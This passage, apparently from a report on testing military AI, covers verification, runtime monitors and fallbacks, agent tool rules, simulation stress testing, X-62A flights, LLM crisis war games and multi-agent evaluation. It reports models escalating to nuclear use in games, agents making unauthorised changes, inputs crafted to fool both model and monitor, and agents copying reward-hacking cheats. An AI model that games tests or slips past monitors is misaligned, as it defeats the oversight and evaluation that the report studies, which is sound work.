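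Text raises the same difficulty. In another test, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies it. The input region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. The winner proved 418 properties and refuted 662. However, a counterexample may not match any sentence a person could write. Nobody has a formula for what makes the staff officer's summaries correct.

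Defenders of verification reply that narrow safety properties are still worth proving. This is convincing for systems that take a few physical measurements, such as ACAS Xu, because the user can state all the relevant inputs as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another contest test covered the entire range of states in simple control tasks, and the winner proved six of the 12 properties and refuted the other six. A drone's flight controls might suit verification even though its vehicle detector does not. A proof applies to only one version of a network, but engineers can run the verifier again after retraining, which helps when they must reprogram a weapon quickly.

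### Monitors and fallbacks

In its guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense describes a design for models that perform well on average but sometimes fail badly. Designers pair the model with a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a decision module chooses between the two in real time. For the vehicle detector, the fallback might be an analyst who examines the raw image. For a drone's steering model, it might be a simple program that flies the drone home.

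The guidebook suggests four questions that the module might consider for each input. The examples below are invented.

| Question | When the module would switch | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown during training? | The drone is lower than on any training flight | A lorry under a net, seen from a normal altitude |
| Is the input outside the range of the data used in training and testing? | An out-of-distribution detector flags the first snow | A small printed patch in a familiar scene |
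| Is the output outside the range seen during training? | The detector draws 400 boxes in one field | A missed lorry, which leaves an ordinary-looking empty field |
| Would a very small change to the input alter the output? | The label flips when the module adds faint noise | A bus that the detector consistently labels as a missile launcher |

The arrangement gives testers more to check. According to the guidebook, they must verify that

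- the monitor reliably identifies, in real time, when the model is and is not dependable,
- the system switches to the fallback and back again promptly and reliably,
- the fallback performs the mission adequately when the system uses it,
- the parts do not interact in harmful ways,
- a human fallback is not undermined by fatigue, inattention, slow responses or bias, and
- the whole system works within the available power and cooling.

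The department warns that the extra parts create new ways to fail and can make the cause of a failure harder to diagnose.

### How a monitor changes the claim

Without a monitor, testers must show that the model is right throughout the operating envelope. With one, they can accept some of the model's mistakes if they show that the monitor detects them and the fallback copes. Suppose the model fails on a share *f* of inputs, and the monitor catches a share *d* of those failures but also raises false alarms on a share *a* of the other inputs. If the fallback fails on a share *g*₁ of the caught failures and a share *g*₀ of the false alarms, the system's failure rate is

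*F* = *f*(1 − *d*) + *fdg*₁ + (1 − *f*)*ag*₀

In an invented example, a model fails on 1% of inputs, and a monitor catches 90% of those failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the other inputs. If the fallback fails 2% of the time after both correct and false alarms, the whole system fails on about 0.2% of inputs. If inputs the model fails on are also hard for the fallback, so that it fails on 30% of them, the system fails on nearly 0.5%.

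A monitor does not necessarily reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of the model's failures, testers need to see it catch 29 failures out of 29. If the model fails on 1% of inputs, producing that many failures takes about 2,900 random tests, nearly as many as the 3,000 failure-free tests that would directly support a 0.1% limit on the model's failure rate. Testers save effort if they can cause failures deliberately, through shift tests or attacks, but the detection rate they measure then applies only to those kinds of failure.

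A monitor can fail on the same inputs as the model if developers trained both on the same images. It can also act too late or raise so many false alarms that operators turn it off. An opponent may design an input that fools both the model and the monitor, as the adaptive attacks on language-model filters did. The opponent may also trigger the monitor on purpose to keep the system on its weaker fallback.

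Some monitors are simple enough to verify separately. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a deterministic "wrapper" that can override an autonomous system and guide it to a safe condition. Such a wrapper might allow a drone's steering command only if the drone could still turn back before leaving its assigned area. Engineers could try to prove that this rule works for every command the model might give, including one caused by a hidden trigger. The proof would still depend on assumptions about wind, turning speed and the accuracy of the drone's position, and an enemy might make some of these assumptions false.

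The department recommends wrappers during testing as well, because they let testers try riskier manoeuvres. It warns that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time is difficult. The boundary must be tight enough to leave time to recover but loose enough to allow useful missions.

### Rules that check an agent's actions

An AI agent acts by sending requests to software tools, for example to open a file or send a message. Designers can place a program between the agent and its tools to check each request against written rules and then allow it, block it or refer it to a person. If the staff officer's model became an agent, the rules might let it read the assigned folder, forbid it to send anything outside the network and require an officer's recorded approval before it redirected a drone.

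These rules do not depend on why the agent made the request. A ban on outside messages applies whether the agent misunderstood, followed a planted instruction or responded to a hidden trigger. Testers can check the program with ordinary software methods, but they must also confirm that the agent cannot bypass it.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They conclude that the documented evidence does not support broad claims about how these systems behave. They think testers could still support narrower claims, including claims about executable constraints, if the methods mature. They also note that after certification, an agent may select new tools or others may add subordinate agents. The constraints should therefore block any tool they do not explicitly allow.

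Rules applied to one request at a time can miss harmful combinations. For example, an agent allowed to read a secret report and search a public website could reveal the report's contents in its search terms. A rule could prevent this by blocking public searches once the agent has opened a secret file, but it would also block harmless searches. No rule about tools would stop the agent from leaving a warning out of a summary.

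## Simulations and live trials of whole systems

A detector that passes every test on stored images can still fail on a drone. The camera shakes, the radio link compresses the pictures, and the receiving software may shrink them before passing them to the model. The images also depend on tactics and on where the operator chooses to fly. If enemy air defences force the drone to fly higher, for example, each lorry covers fewer pixels.

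A system's outputs can also change its later inputs. Suppose the drone's camera turns to follow the detector's box, and the lorry leaves the picture after five missed frames in a row. On recorded video, the detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing any given five frames in a row would be 1 in 100,000. But if a line of trees causes the misses, five in a row may be common. The recording can't show the camera losing the lorry, because the detector wasn't steering the camera when the video was recorded.

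Testers therefore need to run the whole system. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a sequence of increasingly realistic tests: the software in simulation, then the real hardware, then the complete system, and then real-world trials.

### Searching a simulator for failures

A simulator can run thousands of missions, but a random sample may contain few of the dangerous ones. Search-based testing instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next. In *OpenSBT*, Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023) present an open-source framework that connects a simulator, the system under test, a search algorithm and a fitness function, which can score how close each run came to failure. They used it to test automated emergency brakes in two driving simulators.

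For a drone carrying the vehicle detector, a search might work like this:

1. Testers choose the scenario parameters and their ranges, such as altitude, sun angle, haze and the lorry's speed.
2. The program simulates a first batch of missions with values spread across those ranges.
3. It scores each mission. If the operators' threshold is 0.6, a mission in which the lorry's highest confidence score was 0.63 came closer to a miss than one in which it was 0.9.
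4. It keeps the missions closest to failure, changes their values slightly and runs the new versions.
5. It repeats the scoring and changing until it finds failures or uses up the computing budget.

This works best when the confidence score falls gradually. The Pentagon's guidebook on testing AI says a learned model's performance may collapse without warning. If the score drops that suddenly, results from nearby missions won't help the search find the drop.

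Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and lets conditions change during a run. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a learning program acts as the system's adversary. At each time step it picks a disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error, and it earns a reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

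maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

Here, *s* is the state of the simulation at each step, *a* is the disturbance, and *E* is the set of failures. The simulator only has to reset, advance one step, and report whether the run has ended. Testers can therefore use the method on software whose code they cannot read.

Suppose a drone crashes if four successive gusts push it a total of four metres off course, and each push follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one metre. If *x* is the size of each push in metres, the likelihood of a set of four is proportional to exp(−Σ*x*²/2). This is e⁻⁸ for one four-metre push and three of zero, and e⁻² for four one-metre pushes, which are therefore about 400 times as likely. Testers who tried only violent gusts would miss the more probable cause of a crash.

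*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft to find the most likely paths to a mid-air collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. For example, hitting a pedestrian who steps out one metre in front of a fast car reveals little about the car's brakes. They found a wider range of failures when they added knowledge about driving to the search.

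Detailed simulators are also slow. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first found failures in a faster, less detailed simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one. This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching it from the start.

A search of this kind finds failures but does not measure how often they occur. Which failure is "most likely" also depends on the probabilities that testers put into the simulator. They can use weather records to estimate the probabilities for wind, but they have no such records for an enemy's next move.

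### Validating the simulator

When a system fails in simulation, the cause may be a fault in the simulator. To check, testers can fly some real missions, rebuild each one in the simulator with the wind, light and routes they measured, and compare the results mission by mission. The table shows such a comparison, using invented data for 40 missions.

| | Failed in flight | Succeeded in flight |
|---|---|---|
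| **Failed in the simulator** | 6 | 4 |
| **Succeeded in the simulator** | 3 | 27 |

Four of the ten failures in the simulator did not happen in flight, and the simulator missed three of the nine in-flight failures, although the overall failure rates were close, at 25% in the simulator and 22.5% in flight. Testers also avoid flying missions that they expect to end in a crash, so they have the least evidence of the simulator's accuracy on the missions for which they most need it.

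Published comparisons have found large gaps between simulated and real results, and between simulators. In the Dutch road-junction study described earlier, darkness alone lowered a detector's scores much more in simulation than in real images. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes two studies of driver-assistance systems that both found notable discrepancies. One group repeated a search on the same component in two simulators, and another compared simulated results with those from a physical platform.

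In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense also describes some practical problems with simulation. Some decision software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation makes it less realistic. Suppliers may also withhold software or interface documents that testers need, so an agency should settle access to them in the contract. The department advises testers to decide which behaviours they need to evaluate, start with a simple model and add detail where it matters.

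### The X-62A and later flights

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, has provided much of the public evidence on learned software flying a combat aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme began with simulated dogfights, and in August 2020 the winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Software from four developers flew the real aircraft in December 2022, against simulated adversaries and with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the team met no major issues but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results", for which DARPA gave no figures.

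Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so a program could win with a manoeuvre that would break a real aircraft. The team added limits on airframe loads before the live flights.

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). During that period, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). In dogfights against a crewed F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI agents, and they never had to take over, Defense News (2024) reported. Accounts differ on whether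 the 21 flights include the dogfights, and the dogfight results are classified.

The record is stronger evidence for the safety arrangements than for the software. With no takeovers in 21 flights, the zero-failure bound rules out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight. The bound also assumes the software stayed the same, but engineers changed nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average.

Live trials seldom include deliberate misuse, but Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe one that did in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They fitted the X-62A with a filter that gradually blends in a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, area and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Because a person was flying, the trial tested how the filter responds to bad commands,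 but not how often an AI would issue them.

More recent flights have used real sensor data and ordinary aircraft as targets. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38, a training jet. Evaluators would need the number of attempts to calculate a success rate. Intercepts on the same flight are not fully independent, and intercepting a friendly trainer provides little evidence of how the agents would perform against an enemy who uses decoys.

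In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 converted from the standard fleet, with a pilot on board who could switch the agent off. The programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in real warfare and how far people could trust it there.

### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

These flights were closer to developmental experiments than to operational tests. An operational test should determine a system's effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality in combat, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

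The US Air Force has traditionally finished developmental testing of an aircraft before starting operational testing. The National Academies committee concluded that this separation does not suit AI, because developers must retrain models as conditions change. The committee was certain that fielded models would encounter conditions missing from their training data, and called for testing to continue after fielding.

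The Department of Defense recommends mixing live, virtual and constructive elements to test encounters that are too dangerous or expensive to stage in full. A real drone (live) might face a fighter that a person flies in a simulator (virtual) and a missile battery that a computer simulates and controls (constructive). The department also suggests trying software on small, cheap platforms first, though these tests may not reveal interactions that appear only in the full system.

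Its guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it covers an autonomous drone but not the staff officer's language model.

### Combining simulated and live results

Testers can run many more missions in simulation than in live trials, but the simulated missions may be less realistic. Suppose a drone fails on 10% of missions and the simulator's failure rate is wrong by five percentage points. Running a million simulated missions will not reduce that error. The standard error of a rate measured on *n* independent live missions is √(0.1 × 0.9/*n*), which falls to five points at 36 missions. With more than 36 live missions, live trials will usually give the better estimate, regardless of the number of simulations.

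Testers can also use live missions to correct the simulator:

corrected failure rate = simulated rate + average of (live result − simulated result) over the matched missions

Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. In the 40 matched missions above, the correction is −2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.6 points. The live missions alone have the same standard error, so the correction does not make the estimate more precise. If the simulator had disagreed with the flights on only two missions, once in each direction, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points. A simulator that agrees with the flights case by case can therefore save many flights, but only for the kinds of mission that the testers matched. For other kinds, it is more useful for finding failures to check in live flights.

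### Crisis games with language models

Researchers have mostly used crisis games to simulate the kind of work a staff officer does. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play invented countries in conflict. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of those models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

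*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, with newer models. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

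At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation in its 14 roles, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
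| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through a simulated accident after it had already chosen a very aggressive action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its roles in open-ended games and in all of its roles in games with a deadline. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

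Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington research institute and the company Scale AI, asked single questions instead. They put 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each, and the models chose their answers from a fixed list. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but no model chose to use them in more than 2%.

Part of the difference from Payne's 95% arises because his figure counts whole games, each containing many decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference may come from the different models, the scenarios or the way each side's moves provoked the other.

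The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of crisis prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement across five runs is a demanding standard, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would meet it on only 44% of prompts. Such a model would give the same answer in at least four runs on 84% of prompts, but the tested models did so on only 67%. Some scenarios must therefore have produced much less stable answers than others.

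Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect real doctrine. They also cite work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

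### Whether a game predicts real advice

A model may choose force in a game because the game rewards winning and a wrong choice kills nobody. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial"; they have fictional states and set conditions for victory. Some instructions told a player that its opportunity might not come again. A model may also recognise the exercise as a test. In real use, the staff officer's model would have different instructions and a folder of real reports, and it would advise a person. Jensen and colleagues say evaluators should separately test systems configured for such use.

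These objections are good reasons not to treat 95% as a forecast, but weaker reasons not to use games to find conditions that change a model's advice. Officers' war games also lack real stakes, and armed forces still use them to expose weaknesses in plans. Evaluators could test a real system by varying the deadline, language and wording while keeping the facts the same. If the system proposes more violent options whenever the officer mentions a deadline, the agency has a problem to investigate, however often this would happen in real crises.

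The closest equivalent to a live trial would be a staff exercise. Evaluators could give several teams of officers the same crisis and let half the teams use the model. Experts who do not know which teams used it would then grade the plans. Evaluators should also record which of the model's options the officers rejected, because an aggressive suggestion does less harm if officers reliably turn it down.

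## Agents that gather their own inputs

A language model used as an agent chooses many of its own inputs, whereas in a staff exercise evaluators choose the reports it reads. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a large system of such agents. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (2026), the Pentagon stated that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but did not describe the tests.

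Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The office in charge has since changed its name, but its existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

### Why testers cannot list the inputs

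A staff officer might ask an agent whether a bridge can carry heavy vehicles. The agent might search an archive, find an old engineering report, request a new drone image and retrieve a note about flood damage from its memory of last week's work. Each result affects what it looks for next. Testers can fix the question and the available tools, but they cannot list in advance every text and image the agent will receive, and some of that material may contain instructions hidden by an enemy. An agent that makes ten tool calls, choosing from 20 tools each time, can follow 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, different sequences, even before counting different search terms.

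The agent's choices also make experiments harder to interpret. Suppose testers want to know how haze affects an agent that tracks ships. On hazy days, the agent may use radar instead of cameras. If its tracking gets worse, the cause could be the haze or the change of source. Testers can log every input and replay the run with the recorded responses. But if a new version of the agent requests different data, the recording won't include it.

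### The review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice, to find out what established test methods assume. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if the document made clear what the practice examined, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified eight assumptions that the methods stated or directly implied. About a dozen interviews with people in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy helped them interpret the results.

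| What established methods assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses sources during the run |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The agent can gain tools, data feeds and subordinate agents after certification |
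| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of components predict how they behave together | Agents send each other free text that has no fixed specification |
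| A person can supervise the system | The agent's behaviour is harder to predict, and the person has less time to intervene |

The review treats the case for fielding a system as having three parts: claims about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose an agent passes 500 staff scenarios, and an agency claims the agent will give sound advice in next month's operation. The agency must explain why the agent's sources, tools and memory next month will resemble those in the tests. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weakest of the three parts. An agency can complete every required test and still have little basis for predicting how the agent will behave in the field.

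One of their fictional command-post scenarios shows the problem with sampling from classes. An agent that manages forces proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the main force's screening unit an hour before the main force goes into action, leaving it exposed when it is most vulnerable. Testers who sort requests by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and might test only the maintenance move. They could divide the class more finely, but only if they first thought of the relevant distinction.

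### Errors over many steps

The unit to test is the trajectory, the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate states in one run. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a run of 50 steps contains no error is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. Real errors are not independent, because early mistakes affect later steps and some tasks are hard throughout.

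If an agent is 99% reliable at every step, a 50-step run contains half an error on average. The share of runs without errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if the errors all occur in the same few runs. Tests of separate steps cannot show where in this range an agent falls. They also use inputs that testers prepared, whereas an agent that has already made mistakes in a run works from their results. An agent may also detect and repair an error, so testers need to measure how many whole runs succeed.

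### Judging a whole run

An agent can reach a correct answer through unacceptable steps. For example, it might recommend the right bridge after opening a file it had no authority to read. The oracle must therefore check the steps as well as the answer. It can compare the final state of a database with the correct one, apply written rules to the log, or rely on human reviewers. Many developers use a second language model as the judge because it is inexpensive and can process any log.

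*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared these methods on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent could change airline or retail records. When a model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdict agreed with a check of the final records against the correct ones in only 56.2% of conversations. The model passed 92.3% of the conversations that failed this check.

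Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. In 11, they confirmed that the agent had made a change it should not have. The judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when it could read the full transcripts. A stronger model passed 6. When Im gave the stronger model the company's policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

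A simple rule that used no model also caught all 11, by checking whether the agent had changed a record when the task called for no change. Im defined the 11 cases partly by the same test, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The people found 53 conversations in which the agent was wrong to change a record or to leave it alone. The rule caught 24 of these, the ordinary judge caught six to nine, depending on what it could read, and the comparison with the correct records caught 40. Some questions were hard for people too. Even after clarifying the criterion, the two labellers agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 74% of conversations.

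Judges can also appear to detect faults when they do not. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in copies of correct runs from a simulated support desk, then calculated

discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It still missed most replies that contained an invented promise. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run.

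AI judges do better when people give them detailed criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a strong judge with written rubrics agreed with human judgements on 96% of 941 decisions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on narrow checks, such as which files a coding agent had read, but judges struggled when they had to follow all of an agent's actions through a long log. Writing a good rubric requires knowing what a good run looks like, which is the hardest part of assessing military advice.

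An enemy may also try to influence the judge. Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They conclude that model-based judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. For the staff officer's agent, a judge could select runs for analysts to read, as long as the analysts also read a random sample of the runs it passed.

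### Differences between runs

An agent may take a different route each time it receives the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each of *T* tasks several times. If *p*ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, the consistency of the outcomes is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and fails every time on the rest scores 1 for consistency. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task scores 0.36. Their average success rates are the same, but a commander can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores about 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is 0.

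Rabanser and colleagues compare the routes two runs take by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. If one run has four steps and the other is identical except that it omits one of them, the difference is 1/4. This measure weights every step equally, so skipping an authorisation check counts the same as skipping a weather report.

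Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Variation between runs can also hide the effect of a design change. According to Richard and colleagues, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

### Memory and out-of-date evidence

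An agent with a lasting memory can change even if nobody updates its software. In another scenario from the review, an agent maintains a picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences mixed with the sensors' observations, so the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. Current practice does not call for a new test because the software version is the same, even though the agent now relies on memories that did not exist when testers examined it.

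Erasing the agent's memory would restore the tested state but remove the feature the officers need. Evaluators can instead alter one remembered item at a time to see which affect the agent's behaviour. They can also keep a frozen copy of the certified agent and give it a sample of the fielded agent's inputs. If their answers differ, the fielded agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. An analyst still has to decide whether that change is an error or a sensible response to something the agent has learned.

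Correcting a memory can be difficult because the old and new versions may coexist, and other agents may already have copies or summaries of the old one.

### Groups of agents

Armed forces are also planning to use agents in teams. US Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

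Components that work well separately can fail when combined. In one of the review's scenarios, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which produced it less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

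*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads between agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it expects. Agents that stayed honest could either hand in sound code and accept one failed test, or point out that the test was wrong. The table gives results for the model used in most of the experiments.

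| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates (agent working alone) | 7% |
| Only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by another AI that rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |

Part of the effect came from one sentence in the team's instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Testing single agents with the team's exact instructions could therefore have revealed much of the problem. Seeing a cheat had a large separate effect. In a later experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

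Cheating also spread when the record did not label the work as accepted or rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less after the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled the same cheat as accepted.

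These results undermine the common practice of inferring a team's behaviour from tests of single agents. Suppose 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time when working alone. If they act independently, testers would expect about one cheat in a round of work, with a 69% chance of at least one. If the system accepts one agent's cheat and shows it to the other 15, about 14 of them will cheat in the next round at the 94% rate. The test of single agents could therefore be accurate and still predict the team's behaviour very poorly.

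The size of the effect may not carry over to military work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Evaluators could build a military equivalent in which, for example, an agency requires two independent sources for each reported vehicle, but an automatic check only counts references. An agent could pass by citing the same report twice. Evaluators could plant an entry that does this in the shared record and see whether other agents copy it. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work.

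### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues propose replacing the broad claim that an agent is safe or reliable with ten narrower claims. They derive no claim about human supervision, because evidence about supervision depends on studies of people, which they did not review.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a limited role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared operating envelope | Enemy action is hard to describe in advance |
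| Evaluators can recognise a bad plan even when the answer looks acceptable | Review of each step | Labels are expensive and judges make mistakes |
| The system checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Constraints that a program enforces | Mission goals are vaguer than such rules |
| Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs and monitoring | A steady average can hide instability on some tasks |
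| Investigators can trace a change to its cause and decide whether it was justified | Logs, replays and altered memories | A log does not prove what caused the change |
| Corrections reach every affected memory in time | Tests that follow a correction through copies and summaries | Harm can occur before the last copy changes |
| Evaluators have re-established confidence for the complete group of agents | The same scenarios with the agents connected in different ways | Methods for attacking whole groups are immature |
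| Testers can observe and characterise messages between agents | Deliberately altered messages | Free text has no fixed specification |
| Investigators can trace failures to their origin and measure how errors spread | Faults planted at handovers | Well-formed but false messages can pass the checks |
| Monitors detect new abilities or goals that emerge in the group | Measures of how behaviour changes over time | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

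In practice, the main remedy is to give the agent a bounded role, run each test many times and let the evidence expire.

Bounded roles have a precedent in automated driving, where developers declare the road types, weather and speeds that a vehicle can handle. The staff officer's agent might be limited to comparing supply routes in one region, using four named databases. Testers would then have fewer trajectories to sample. An enemy could still put false information in a database, and the agency would still need enforced rules that block all other tools and databases.

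Repeated runs can reveal a change in behaviour, but small changes take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, testers need about 200 runs before the change and 200 after it for each kind of task. That many runs may be feasible in simulation, but not in exercises with officers. The runs must also start from the same memory, so they cannot show how months of new memories will affect the agent's behaviour.

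An agency could declare an agent's test results invalid after 30 days, when the agent gains a new tool, or when its behaviour departs from a baseline. A time limit is easy to apply but arbitrary. A behavioural limit needs a threshold, and Richard and colleagues identify choosing that threshold as a primary unresolved problem. They also warn that if the baseline updates itself, it can shift along with a slow decline and leave it undetected. Someone must also have the authority to withdraw the agent when its test results become invalid, even if a commander is relying on it during an operation.

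The remedy would help agencies avoid claiming more than their tests support, which is a good reason to adopt it. Agencies would still need to work out how many runs are enough and how long the results remain valid.

### The limits of the review and the case for simpler agents

Richard and colleagues studied public documents, so classified programmes or informal practice may already address some of the gaps. They also chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They inferred the effects on test methods from the properties of agents, not from experiments. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command and control.

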